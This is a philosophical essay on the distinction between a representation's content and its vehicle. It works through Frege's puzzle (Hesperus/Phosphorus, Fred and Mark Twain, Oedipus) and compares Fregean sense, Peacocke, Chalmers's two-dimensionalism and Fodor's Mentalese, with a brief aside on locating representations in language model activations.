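# Representational content and its vehicles: Frege's puzzle and the attribution of beliefs to machine learning systems

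## Vehicles, contents and Frege's puzzle

A representation stands for something or presents the world as being a certain way. Maps, sentences, photographs and beliefs are representations. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about and what makes it true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The vehicle is the particular thing that carries this content, such as ink on paper, a sound, or a pattern of activity in a brain.

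The distinction bears on a puzzle that the German logician Gottlob Frege published in 1892, about how a rational person can believe something of a thing under one name and deny it of the same thing under another. Frege's followers answer by adding a second layer to content, while their opponents try to explain the puzzle using only two vehicles for one content. The dispute now matters in practice because researchers are trying to work out what machine learning systems represent, and perhaps believe, by examining the numbers inside them.

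### Maps, sentences and beliefs

On a map, a thin blue line may represent a river. The line is the vehicle and the course of the river is the content. If the river changes course, the map becomes inaccurate even though the line has not changed. The name "Danube" beside the line refers to the Danube, which is the name's referent. Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for.

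A German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" have said the same thing in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) uses this pair to introduce propositions, the things that sentences express and that are true or false in the first instance. On the usual view, propositions are also what people believe. If both speakers believe that the earth is round, they stand in the same relation, belief, to the same proposition, though they would express it in different words.

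A belief is a state that represents how things are and, together with the believer's desires, helps produce her behaviour. It has both a vehicle and a content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan takes the vehicle to be a physical state or structure whose causal powers produce behaviour, and the content to be what that state means.

A Russellian proposition, named after Bertrand Russell, is a content individuated only by the objects and properties it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* gives the example of the proposition that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 meters high, which has the mountain itself, rather than a description of it, as a constituent. By contrast, "The inventor of bifocals was bald" concerns a particular man only because he happens to fit the description. If the contents of beliefs are Russellian, the belief that Mark Twain was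 a famous author and the belief that Samuel Clemens was a famous author have the same content, since Twain was Clemens. Much of what follows depends on whether contents should be divided more finely than this.

### Mixing up vehicle and content

In *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth* (1991), Ruth Millikan describes how philosophers confuse what a representation is about with what the representation itself is like. She illustrates a less subtle form of the mistake with a story about her daughter, who as a small child woke one morning in Millikan's bed and announced that she had seen her mother's dream. The girl thought the dream must have been her mother's because it was in her mother's bed.

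The mistake is easy to spot with words and pictures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* observes that the name "Istanbul" has eight letters, while the city has none. *First mention of 'content/vehicle' distinction?*, a blog post on the history of the term "vehicle", quotes further examples from a 1992 paper by Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne: gigantic pictures of microscopic objects, and someone shouting the words "softly, on tiptoe".

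Vehicles and contents are harder to keep apart in the case of brains. Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss the mistaken assumption that the order in which brain events occur fixes the order in which a person experiences things. The sentence "B happened after A" mentions B first but represents A as the earlier event. A brain could likewise register two events in one order and represent them as happening in the other.

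Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, credits the distinction between vehicles and contents to Dennett and Millikan, who both published on it in 1991. Dennett thought she was probably right, but the blogger later found that he had written about vehicles in 1978 and 1969. For Hurley, contents belong to the personal level, where a person thinks that snow is white. Vehicles are the subpersonal events, processes or states that causally explain how she comes to think it. We cannot assume that vehicles share the properties of contents, or vice versa.

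Hurley is interested in an inference from content to vehicle. Thoughts have recombinable parts, so someone who can think that Jason loves Patty can normally also think that Patty loves Jason. Defenders of a "language of thought" hold that the brain states behind these thoughts must have recombinable parts too, like sentences in an inner language. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, allow that they may not need to. For Hurley, anyone who insists on sentence-like vehicles simply because contents have that structure seems to have confused vehicle with content. Inner sentences might still exist, but that would be an empirical finding.

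Hurley adds a thought experiment about Mycroft and Marlowe, who both talk, read and argue logically. Mycroft has neatly structured inner symbols, but a Martian philosopher programmed his brain and then abandoned him, and he does most of his "thinking" from an armchair. Marlowe has only a neural network without such symbols, which was trained by upbringing, education and conversation and is still being tuned by his dealings with the world. Hurley finds it intuitive that Marlowe has the better claim to be a real thinker. The example is some evidence against requiring inner syntax, though a convinced defender of inner sentences may not share her intuition. It also doesn't show that neural networks in general can think, because Marlowe's claim depends on his continuing interaction with things and people.

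### Frege's puzzle in two forms

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Both are the planet Venus. Anyone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without looking at the sky, whereas it took astronomy to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But if a name contributes only its referent to the content of a sentence, both sentences have the same content, roughly that Venus is Venus, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn something from the second.

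Frege's puzzle also arises for sentences that are not identity statements. Suppose the Superman stories are true. Lois Lane accepts "Superman is strong" and rejects "Clark Kent is strong", because she does not know that her colleague Clark is Superman. Both sentences attribute the same property to the same man, so they must have the same truth-value, but they differ in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* calls cognitive significance.

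Frege's puzzle also arises for attitude reports, sentences that state what someone believes, wants or hopes. Classical logic has a rule for substituting names. From an identity *a* = *b* and a sentence containing *a*, one may infer the sentence that results from putting *b* in its place. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. There is nothing wrong with that. But consider:

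- Superman is Clark Kent.
- Lois believes that Superman can fly.
- So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

Both premises are true in the story, and the conclusion seems false. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Lois's ignorance of the identity explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself, but it cannot explain how two truths led to an apparent falsehood, because her knowledge of the identity was not a premise of the argument. The substitution rule would even imply that she does know it. Lois surely realizes that Superman is Superman, so by one substitution she realizes that Superman is Clark Kent.

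A principle that Saul Kripke named Disquotation connects the two forms. If someone sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence, she believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and also "Clark Kent is not strong". If the two names contribute the same thing, she believes a proposition and its negation, which is ordinarily a mark of irrationality. But there is nothing wrong with Lois's reasoning; she just lacks a piece of information. Frege can avoid calling her irrational because he holds that names have a sense as well as a referent, and that these two names differ in sense. Kripke instead blamed our practice of reporting beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

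### Fred and the death of Mark Twain

Kripke's diagnosis raises the question of what the puzzle is about. In *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, Heck (2012) insists that how the verb "believes" works in English is a question for linguistics, separate from the psychological question of what beliefs are. The answers may not match. Some Russellians, including Nathan Salmon, hold that our sense that Lois does not believe that Clark can fly is no guide to whether the sentence "Lois believes that Clark can fly" is literally true. Even if they are right about the English sentence, what goes on in Lois's mind remains an open question.

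Heck therefore sets aside intuitions about belief reports and asks what contents must be like if beliefs are to explain what people do and feel. If the content of a belief were just its truth-value, there would be only two contents to believe. Everyone has at least one true belief and one false one, so everyone would believe everything there is to believe, and no belief could explain why one person acts differently from another. This absurdly coarse view fails because it cannot explain such differences, whatever anyone thinks about the word "believes". The same test applies to finer-grained views, including the one Heck calls naïve, on which belief is a two-place relation between a thinker and a Russellian proposition.

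Suppose Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books, but the news does not affect him personally. Later, the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died. Sam was a neighbour Fred was very fond of, and now Fred is upset. The obvious explanation is that he has just come to believe that Sam Clemens has died. But Sam Clemens was Mark Twain. On the naïve view, Fred has believed this since he read the paper, so the belief cannot explain his change of mood.

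Two variations show how odd this is. If Fred had never opened the paper, or had read only about the death of Clem Samuels, a different man whom he knew slightly, the naïve theorist could accept the obvious explanation. Only the item about Twain prevents this, and it seems to rule out any explanation in terms of a change in what Fred believes. It is very hard to see why news that left him unmoved should limit how we can explain his grief an hour or a day later.

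The story does not depend on whether any belief report is true. Fred's grief needs explaining, and he would grieve even if English had no verb for believing. Philosophers call such situations Frege cases, in which a thinker represents one thing in two ways without treating them as ways of representing the same thing. Frege cases also arise for desires. In another of Heck's examples, Lex Luthor has long wanted to destroy Superman and now also wants to destroy Clark Kent, because he thinks Clark is passing information to Superman.

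Heck concludes that Fred acquires a new belief from the grocer. Showing that this belief has a new *content* requires a further argument, because Fred might have two beliefs with the same content. In that case, the beliefs must differ in some other way, and the natural candidate is their vehicles.

### What "separable" can mean

People often say that content can be separated from its vehicle. This could be any of three claims, and it is easy to move from an obvious one to a controversial one without noticing.

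One content can have many vehicles, as the German and English sentences about snow show, and hardly anybody disputes this. Two people whose brains differ in countless details can both believe that the earth is round. But this doesn't establish which differences between vehicles matter to a thinker. "Twain has died" in blue ink and the same sentence in black ink are in a sense different vehicles, but the difference would not matter to Fred.

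One type of vehicle can also have different contents. "I am hungry" expresses one thing when Fred utters it and another when the grocer does. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He argued that an inhabitant whose inner states duplicate Fred's would be thinking about that liquid when he thought "water is wet". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* states the general thesis that words for natural kinds mean what they do because we interact causally with those kinds. Some philosophers resist this thesis, or hold that Fred and his duplicate also share a further kind of content. But if Putnam is right, inspecting a vehicle in isolation will not always reveal what it is about.

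The disputed claim is that differences of vehicle *alone* can explain what Frege introduced sense to explain. On this view, Fred has two inner representations with the same content, that this man has died, and his affection for his neighbour connects with only one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege and Russell both held that whenever someone can rationally mistake one thing for two, the contents of his thoughts differ. Anyone who accepts the disputed claim must give up this principle.

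Millikan thinks that Frege made the same mistake as her daughter. Roughly, she thinks he confused sameness in the vehicle with a representation of sameness. A thinker who uses one inner name twice does not thereby represent that both uses concern the same thing, and likewise using two inner names does not represent any difference in what they name. She compares this to a mistake Kant found in Hume, that of taking a succession of representations for a representation of succession. A later chapter, *Content and Vehicle in Perception* (2000), discusses the familiar doctrine that a thinker who fails to recognize that two thoughts refer to the same thing must be thinking of it in two different ways. She traces this doctrine to a mistaken picture of how we reidentify things.

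Her opponents have a serious reply, which Heck sets out. Psychological explanation is supposed to work through what mental states represent, as opposed to, say, their neurological properties. If Fred's two beliefs have the same content, appealing to the difference between them can look like appealing to his neurons. The vehicle theorist therefore needs to show that some differences between vehicles belong in psychology and others, such as the difference between blue and black ink, do not. The dispute may also be partly verbal. Many philosophers who call contents Russellian add a third item to the belief relation, a "guise" under which the thinker takes the proposition, and Heck asks why the guise should not count as part of the content. It is hard to settle the dispute without an independent account of what makes a feature of a belief part of its content.

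Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe how neuroscientists settle on vehicles and contents together, revising each in light of the other. Researchers may first suppose that a neuron's firing rate carries the information, and later come to think that the timing of its firing does. Philosophers stipulate in their examples that the content stays fixed while the vehicle varies, but scientists have to find out what the vehicle is, and usually rely on a guess about content to do so.

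This problem takes an unusual form in language models, because every number inside them can be measured. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Training fixes the numbers called weights, which in ordinary use stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes other numbers, called activations, as it processes each input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's forum post for people who study the insides of such networks, proposes that the vehicles could be the activations of particular units, or regions or directions in activation space, where each point is a possible pattern of activations. When a model processes "Mark Twain has died", then, a vehicle that represents Twain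 on that occasion would lie among the activations the sentence produces. Whatever the model retains about Twain between texts has to be in the weights.

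## The case for sense as part of content

Fregeans hold that Fred's two beliefs differ in content. Their argument is easier to follow with the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Suppose a photographer knows both names but doesn't know that both stand for Venus. A magazine has asked her for a picture of Phosphorus. One evening she sees Hesperus but doesn't photograph it.

1. She understands "Hesperus is in the sky" and "Phosphorus is in the sky". She accepts the one and rejects the other, and there is nothing irrational in this.
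2. Since she sincerely accepts "Hesperus is in the sky", she has a belief with the content of that sentence.
3. Beliefs explain what people do through their contents. Given what she wants, a belief with the content of "Phosphorus is in the sky" would have sent her to her camera. She left it alone.
4. So she had no belief with that content, and the two sentences differ in content.
5. The sentences are alike except for the names, and the names have the same referent. So a name must contribute something to content besides its referent.

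Fregeans call this further contribution sense. Step 5 assumes that the content of a sentence depends on the contents of its parts. Speaks (2013), in *Individuating Fregean sense*, calls this principle plausible if not uncontroversial. Most objections are to step 3. Fodor, for example, would say that she has two mental symbols with the same content and that the difference between the symbols explains what she does.

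Sense also plays a role in reasoning. The photographer believes that Phosphorus is what the magazine wants and that Hesperus is in the sky, but she can't conclude from these beliefs that what the magazine wants is in the sky. Both beliefs are about Venus, so something other than reference has to block the inference. As Heck explains, Frege uses sameness of sense as the standard for whether an argument equivocates. The photographer's inference would equivocate between two senses, much as an argument about banks might equivocate between river banks and financial banks.

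This conclusion concerns beliefs and need not carry over to the meanings of English sentences. In *The Sense of Communication*, Heck describes a "Hybrid View" on which beliefs have these finer contents, but swapping one name for another with the same referent does not ordinarily change a sentence's meaning.

### When do two contents differ?

Two sentences have the same content, on Frege's test, if anyone who recognises either as true must thereby recognise the other as true. Gareth Evans, who defended a version of Frege's theory in the 1970s, used a test for difference, on which two sentences express different thoughts if someone could understand both at the same time and coherently take different attitudes to them.

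Christopher Peacocke applies the idea to concepts, by which he means the parts of a content rather than anything in the head. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2007) quotes his criterion, which is that two concepts are distinct if and only if replacing one with the other, in one or more places in some complete content, can change whether that content is potentially informative. The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" express different concepts because "Hesperus is Phosphorus" informed astronomers, while "Hesperus is Hesperus" informs nobody.

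Such tests need a lot of refinement. A person who is drunk or exhausted may doubt almost anything, so the thinker must be rational and reflective and must understand the sentences. Even then, the tests assign the same sense to any two sentences that every such thinker would see to be true, whatever they are about. Speaks supposes that these problems have solutions and raises a deeper one. To decide whether "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense as we use them now, we imagine somebody in antiquity who was unsure whether Hesperus was Phosphorus. Her utterances are not ours, so they must stand in some relation to ours that makes her doubts relevant, and Speaks asks whether this relation guarantees sameness of sense.

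To apply Frege's criterion to some sentences, we look at others related to them, and Speaks considers whether this relation guarantees sameness of sense. If it doesn't, the sentences we look at may differ in meaning from the ones we are testing, and with a few further assumptions he derives the absurd result that every sentence differs in sense from itself. If it does, we need to know when utterances share a sense before we can apply a test that was supposed to settle that question. Speaks concludes that any plausible reading of Frege's criterion is empty.

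This problem seems to affect the photographer less than the ancient astronomer, because she has both sentences in mind herself and nobody has to match her utterances with anyone else's. The problem arises when we want to say, as Fregeans do, that two people have the same sense in mind. An account of what senses are would help here.

### Frege's senses

For Frege, a sense is an abstract entity that belongs to no particular mind. A name expresses its sense and designates its referent. The sense of "Hesperus" might present Venus as the bright body in the evening sky, and the sense of "Phosphorus" might present it as the bright body in the morning sky. Someone can grasp both senses without knowing that they present the same planet. Frege calls the sense of a whole sentence a thought. *Freges Mature Metavocabulary*, a set of course notes, stresses that by this he means what someone thinks, not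 the act of thinking it.

Frege also used senses to explain attitude reports. He thought that in "She believes that Phosphorus is in the sky", the name stands for its usual sense and not for the planet. "Hesperus" would stand for a different sense there, so the two names are not interchangeable in the report, even though Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Frege insisted on abstract senses because he thought communication requires people to share meanings, and that nobody can share the ideas in another person's head. Margolis and Laurence answer that he confused types with tokens. A token is a particular instance, such as this printed "snow is white", and a type is what such instances have in common. Two people never produce the same token, but they often produce tokens of the same type, and Margolis and Laurence see no reason why the same shouldn't hold for mental representations. So shareability alone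 is a weak reason to prefer senses to vehicles. Frege himself allowed in a footnote that two speakers may attach different senses to the name "Aristotle", though he thought this should not happen in a perfect language.

### Peacocke's possession conditions

Frege left somewhat open what it takes to have one sense in mind rather than another. In Peacocke's theory, each concept is identified by its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must be like to have that concept. To have the concept "or", according to Heck's summary, a thinker need only find certain inferences compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything more basic. These are the inferences from A to "A or B", from B to "A or B", and from "A or B" to C when C follows from A and also from B. The thinker doesn't need any particular opinions about A, B or C, so people who disagree about nearly everything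 can still share the concept.

Conditions for names are harder to write down. One possible condition is that a thinker has the concept *Hesperus* only if seeing the planet in the evening inclines her, without further inference, to judge "That is Hesperus". The condition for *Phosphorus* would be similar, but for seeing the planet in the morning. The photographer meets both conditions, and doing so does not require her to judge that Hesperus is Phosphorus. These conditions are crude, since a blind person can surely think about Hesperus, but they suggest how one planet could fall under two concepts.

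A person presumably meets such a condition because of some representation in her head, so one could say that the representation is the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) quotes Peacocke's objection. There may be concepts that no human being will ever acquire, because we aren't clever enough or because the sun will destroy us first, and it makes no sense to speak of mental representations that are in nobody's mind. One can again reply by distinguishing types from tokens. A concept that nobody ever acquires would be a type of mental representation without tokens, like a word that nobody ever utters.

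### Inferential role

Ned Block's version stays closer to psychology. He takes the relevant kind of content, which he calls narrow content, to be conceptual role, the part a representation plays in a thinker's reasoning, perception and action. If Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may not, because he may think he is Napoleon. The two beliefs are true in the same circumstances but can have different effects. If a woman named Smith believes "I am in danger of being run over", she will jump too, though her belief is about herself and not Block. Block argues that psychology needs a notion of content that groups Smith's belief with his own first belief.

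The photographer's two names also have different roles. "Hesperus is in the sky" leads her to draw conclusions about the evening, while "Phosphorus is in the sky" leads her to draw conclusions about the morning and go to her camera. As Margolis and Laurence point out, we can explain this without appealing to anything outside her mind.

Critics have doubted that such a role is content. Content is supposed to be true or false of the world, and it is not obvious how a pattern of causes and effects in someone's head could be either.

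### Two functions from possible worlds

In *The Components of Content (1995 version)*, Chalmers (1995) tries to meet this worry with a kind of content that depends only on the thinker's internal state and still has truth-conditions. He argues that each concept has two intensions, functions that take a possible world and return what the concept picks out there.

A concept's *primary* intension maps a world to whatever the concept would refer to if that world turned out to be the actual one. The world needs a centre, which is a marked individual and a marked time, because "I" and "the evening sky" pick out different things from different places. The concept's *secondary* intension maps a world to whatever the concept picks out there if we hold the actual world fixed and treat the other as merely a way things could have been.

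Let F(*v*, *w*) be the referent of a concept in world *w* if centred world *v* turns out to be actual. The primary intension maps each *v* to F(*v*, *v*), ignoring the centre of *v* in the second argument. The secondary intension maps each *w* to F(*a*, *w*), where *a* is the thinker's actual world. Both intensions give the same referent at the actual world.

In another world *v*, the bright bodies in the evening and morning skies are different planets. Very roughly, the primary intension of "Hesperus" picks out the evening planet at *v*, and that of "Phosphorus" picks out the morning one. At our own world, both pick out Venus. Because both names refer to Venus here, their secondary intensions pick out Venus in every world where it exists. So "Hesperus is Phosphorus" has one content that could not have been false, which a Russellian will recognise, and another that rules out worlds like *v*.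 The astronomers' discovery taught them that they did not live in such a world, which the photographer has not yet learned.

This account specifies precisely what is informative about the identity without listing the photographer's inferences. "Bright body in the evening sky" is only shorthand, since Chalmers thinks that a perfect finite description of a primary intension may be impossible. It is less clear how much the account explains. In later versions of the theory, Chalmers ties these intensions to what can be known a priori, that is, without relying on observation. *epistemic 2D*, a handout on these versions, objects that this makes it true merely by definition that a sentence has a necessary intension exactly when it is a priori. Chalmers accepts that the link holds by definition.

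Primary intensions also fail to distinguish some beliefs. "Seven is prime" and a theorem whose proof fills a book are both true at every centred world, so they have the same primary intension, yet someone can believe that seven is prime and doubt the theorem. Distinguishing the two beliefs would require adding structure to the content, for instance by including the intensions of each sentence's parts and the way they combine.

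### How does anyone grasp a sense?

Fregeans say that a thinker "grasps" senses, and Margolis and Laurence object that this is a metaphor for a relation nobody has explained. If senses are abstract, they have no causes or effects, so grasping them cannot be a causal relation, and Margolis and Laurence find it utterly mysterious what else it could be. According to *Frege and the fundamental abstraction*, Frege refused to give an account of grasping and claimed that it was a matter for psychology.

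One Fregean response, which Stainton and Viger (2000) argue for in *Review Essay*, is that senses are abstract but are not objects as numbers are. In Frege's system, a person has access to a number by grasping the sense of a numeral. If senses were objects of the same kind, she would need something else to have access to them, and so on without end. Following Michael Dummett, Stainton and Viger suggest that grasping a sense is understanding a sentence that expresses it, and that understanding a sentence is an ability to use it correctly. Dejnožka (2022) reports in *Twenty Fregean Ways to Quantify Over Frege's Senses* that Dummett came to agree that senses are neither objects nor functions.

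Beck (2013), in *Sense, Mentalese, and Ontology*, argues that Fregeans can withstand Margolis and Laurence's objection that mind-independence makes senses suspect in a way that symbols in the head are not. Beck also argues that working out how they can do so clarifies what senses must be to count as a harmless alternative to mental symbols.

Measurement suggests one way to fill in such a reply. When we say that a parcel weighs five kilograms, we use the number five to classify a physical condition of the parcel, and that condition moves the needle on the scale. The number is abstract and exerts no force on the parcel, but nobody thinks this makes weight mysterious. Similarly, a Fregean could use a sense to classify a state of the photographer. That state makes her reach for the camera or leave it, and a possession condition would specify which state it has to be. Grasping the sense would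 then simply be a matter of being in the right kind of state.

I think a reply along these lines takes most of the sting out of the grasping objection.

However, this requires Fregeans to identify kinds of state such that nobody can be in the same kind of state twice without noticing that she is thinking of the same thing.

### Only one handle

Fodor pressed this point in his 1998 book *Concepts*. Somebody might think of the number two as the only even prime and as the sum of one and one without realising that these are the same number. Senses, like numbers, are outside our minds, so it seems that somebody could also grasp one sense in two ways. If the photographer could do that, she might accept one sentence and reject another with the same sense, and Frege's puzzle would arise again for senses. Fodor writes that Frege needs modes of presentation that are "guaranteed to have only one handle",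 and that he can't get them "just by wanting it".

Stainton and Viger answer this question with the example of Juan, a fervent Uruguayan nationalist who is fluent in English and Spanish. Juan is slightly more inclined to infer that Latin philosophers were gifted when he thinks of Cicero as "Cicerón". Frege would say that the two names have the same sense, so Juan has one sense and two ways of thinking. But Frege never claimed that sense accounts for every psychological difference. He allowed that words also have a tone or colouring, which is mental and can vary while the thought stays the same. On this reply, Fodor's question wrongly assumes that each sense allows only one way of thinking.

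The reply works for Juan, who presumably knows that Cicero is Cicerón. It is less convincing for a thinker who doesn't know that she has grasped the same sense twice. Tone can make a sentence more stirring, but it can't make it rational to accept that sentence and reject another with the same sense, because Frege introduced sense to explain such differences. A Fregean has to say that there are two senses wherever a thinker can rationally accept one sentence and doubt the other. Heck remarks that imposing this constraint is not the same as having a theory that meets it.

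### Two symbols for "or"

Heck tests Peacocke's theory with a language that has two symbols for "or", ∨ and ⋎. Both have the usual truth-table, and a speaker finds the same inferences compelling with each. Peacocke's possession condition therefore implies that the symbols express one concept. But it seems she could believe A ∨ B without believing A ⋎ B. If so, she has a belief with a certain content and lacks another with the same content, and the Fregean is in the same position as the Russellian was with Fred.

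She can prove that A ∨ B and A ⋎ B are equivalent. A ⋎ B follows from A, and also from B, by the rule for introducing ⋎, so it follows from A ∨ B. The same reasoning works in the other direction. Anyone who has mastered both symbols would presumably see this.

Heck replies that the proof, though not difficult, isn't utterly trivial, so a speaker could discover the equivalence. The Fregean then has to explain a discovery that involves no new sense. Establishing that A ∨ B and A ⋎ B are equivalent *whatever* A and B are also takes reasoning about sentences in general, and a person can use "or" perfectly well without being able to do that. Even if we say that she grasps the concepts incompletely, her two beliefs still differ in some way that their contents don't capture, provided that possession conditions fix everything about what her beliefs represent.

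How much this proves depends on what sense is for. If sense is meant to capture what an ideally reflective thinker could doubt, a Fregean need not worry, since a minute's reflection would settle the matter. Chalmers's intensions, which are the same for both sentences, would fit that purpose. But the case for sense began with a person who left her camera in its bag, and an explanation of what people actually do has to cover what they do before they have reflected.

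Margolis and Laurence give a similar case that uses names and needs no invented logic. Bob overhears people at a party discussing Noam Chomsky, a famous writer on politics. Later he overhears others discussing Noam Chomsky, a famous writer on linguistics and philosophy, and assumes that this is a different man. He soon forgets the details and remembers only that each is a famous writer. His two concepts now have the same referent and, it seems, the same conceptual role, but he can still think that this Chomsky is not that one. Each concept is linked to its own stock of memories, but this doesn't show that their roles differ, since the stocks match and are separate only because Bob has two concepts.

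### If every inference counts

A Fregean could try to rule out all such cases by letting every inference count towards content. On this radically holistic view, two beliefs differ in content if a thinker would infer anything different from them. Heck thinks only this view has a chance of guaranteeing one handle per sense, and even it may allow exceptions if two beliefs are perfect mirror images of each other.

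If the content of a belief depends on every conclusion a person would draw from it, as holism holds, people will almost never share a content. No two of us would draw exactly the same conclusions from "Hesperus is in the sky", so no two of us who accept it would believe the same thing. Frege wanted senses to be public, but this holism makes them about as private as the mental ideas he distinguished them from.

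Heck's main complaint about the radically holistic view involves only one person. If Fred had never believed that Clemens once lived in Missouri, the grocer's news would have upset him just as much, and we want to say that this is because he would still have believed that Clemens was his neighbour. The radically holistic view rules out this explanation. Without the belief about Missouri, Fred would have drawn slightly different inferences from all his other beliefs about Clemens, so on that view he would have had different beliefs, which he would have expressed in the same words. Psychologists could no longer say what Fred would have done if some irrelevant detail had been different.

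Stainton and Viger admit that Dummett's view of understanding involves a milder holism. For Dummett, grasping the sense of a word means seeing what it contributes to a whole range of sentences, which requires having a language. They think this is harmless, because a change of opinion need not change the sense of a word, and two speakers who use a word by the same conventions can disagree about a great deal. But if only some inferences count, someone can again have two symbols that agree on all of those inferences and still treat them as different. To avoid both problems, a Fregean would have to pick out enough inferences to separate Bob's two Chomskys, but few enough to leave Fred's beliefs unchanged when we take away Missouri. Bob's case suggests that no such selection exists, because the only inferences that would tell the two apart already depend on his having two concepts.

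Heck points out that the Fregean explanation of Fred's grief includes little about the senses themselves. On this explanation, Fred connects his affection for his neighbour with only one of the two reported deaths because he associates one sense with "Twain" and another with "Clemens". Swapping the two senses would leave the explanation unchanged, since it requires only that they be different.

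## Fodor's view that two mental symbols can share one content

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Frege that something besides reference must separate Fred's belief about Twain from his belief about Clemens. He thought Fred has two mental symbols that affect him differently because they differ in form, not because they have a further layer of content. Both symbols refer to the same man and, in Fodor's view, have no other meaning. Fodor held this position for decades but changed his mind about what it implies for psychology.

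### Belief as a relation to an inner sentence

Fodor called the system of symbols in which people think Mentalese. On his theory, as Aydede describes it in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone believes that snow is white if she has a Mentalese sentence that means that snow is white and this sentence plays the role of a belief in her mind. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in her "belief box", which means, roughly, that perception and inference produce it and that it combines with her desires to produce further sentences and actions. The term describes the sentence's role, not its location in the brain. If she merely wants snow to be white, the same sentence is in her "desire box".

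The meaning of a Mentalese sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are arranged. Thinking is a process in which some sentences cause others, and it responds only to the form of the sentences. For example, a process might take any two sentences of the form P and IF P THEN Q and produce Q. It works the same way whatever P and Q mean, yet Q is always true when both of the original sentences are.

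On this theory, belief relates a person, a Mentalese sentence and the proposition that the sentence expresses. Aydede sees an advantage over the view that belief relates a person directly to a proposition, because a sentence in the brain, unlike an abstract proposition, is physical and has effects.

For Fodor, the Mentalese symbol DOG refers to dogs because of a law-like causal connection between dogs and occurrences of DOG. Nothing that a person believes about dogs is part of the symbol's content. A vet and a toddler can both have a symbol that means *dog*, even if the toddler thinks that dogs are small horses. Rupert (2008) explains in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases* that Fodor still allows beliefs to be among the mechanisms that link a symbol to its referent. The toddler might use her belief that dogs bark to pick them out, but DOG would not therefore mean *thing that barks*.

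*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes Fodor's 1994 book *The Elm and the Expert* as an attempt to reconcile this account of content with the computational account of thinking. The two are in tension because thinking responds to the form of symbols, and symbols that differ in form can have the same referent.

### Oedipus and his two symbols

Oedipus, in the Greek story, marries Jocasta, the queen of Thebes, without knowing that she is his mother. In Fodor's terms, he has two Mentalese symbols for her, J and M. Suppose that his boxes contain these sentences:

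- Belief: IF I TAKE THE THRONE, I MARRY J
- Desire: I MARRY J
- Desire: NOT (I MARRY M)

Suppose also that he plans by two rules. A pursuit rule takes a desire of the form P and a belief of the form IF Q, P, and produces an intention to do Q. An avoidance rule takes a desire of the form NOT P and a belief of the form IF Q, P, and cancels any intention to do Q.

The pursuit rule applies because I MARRY J occurs in both his desire and his belief, so he intends to take the throne. The avoidance rule doesn't apply, because his belief contains I MARRY J rather than I MARRY M, so nothing cancels the intention. I MARRY J and I MARRY M are true in exactly the same circumstances, but whether the rules apply depends only on the form of the sentences.

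Years later, Oedipus learns the truth and comes to believe J IS M. He can now replace J with M in his other beliefs and derive IF I TAKE THE THRONE, I MARRY M. If he had believed this earlier, the avoidance rule would have applied and he would have stayed away. On Fodor's view, J IS M has the same content as J IS J, which Oedipus presumably believed all along. But only J IS M lets him replace one symbol with the other. Fodor can therefore explain how astronomers could learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" without learning a new Russellian proposition.

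Fodor also used the two symbols to defend Oedipus against the charge of irrationality. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, quote a 1990 passage in which Fodor says that a belief's truth depends only on its content, while a believer's rationality also depends on the vehicle. Oedipus could seek to marry Jocasta and abhor incest without being irrational, because the vehicle of his belief was "J is eligible" and not "Mother is eligible".

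### Frege cases as exceptions to psychological laws

This leaves open whether the difference between J and M belongs in psychology. In 1982, Fodor thought that specifying a desire only by the things it is about was generally too weak to explain behaviour. In a passage Heck quotes, Fodor observes that Oedipus's desire to marry Jocasta would then be the same as a desire to marry his mother, or the tallest woman in Greece. Only describing it as a desire to marry Jocasta helps explain what Oedipus tried to do.

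In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor argued that psychological laws might mention only referents. One such law is that people who want something and believe they can bring it about will try to do so, other things being equal. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it, yet he set about marrying her. If the law concerns only which woman he was thinking of, he seems to be a counterexample. Fodor replied that Oedipus is instead an exception, because laws outside fundamental physics generally hold only when other things are equal, and in Frege cases they are not.

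Anyone could save a bad law by calling every counterexample an exception, so Fodor needed an independent reason to exclude Oedipus. Aydede and Robbins find this premised on three claims:

1. You cannot choose A over B unless you believe that you would prefer A to B if you knew all the facts.
2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology of beliefs and desires can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

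Fodor inferred that people are normally in "epistemic equilibrium", meaning that knowing everything relevant would not make them act differently. Oedipus was not in equilibrium when he married Jocasta. If Fodor was right, every psychology of belief and desire, including one that appeals to Fregean senses, has to treat Oedipus's marriage as an aberration.

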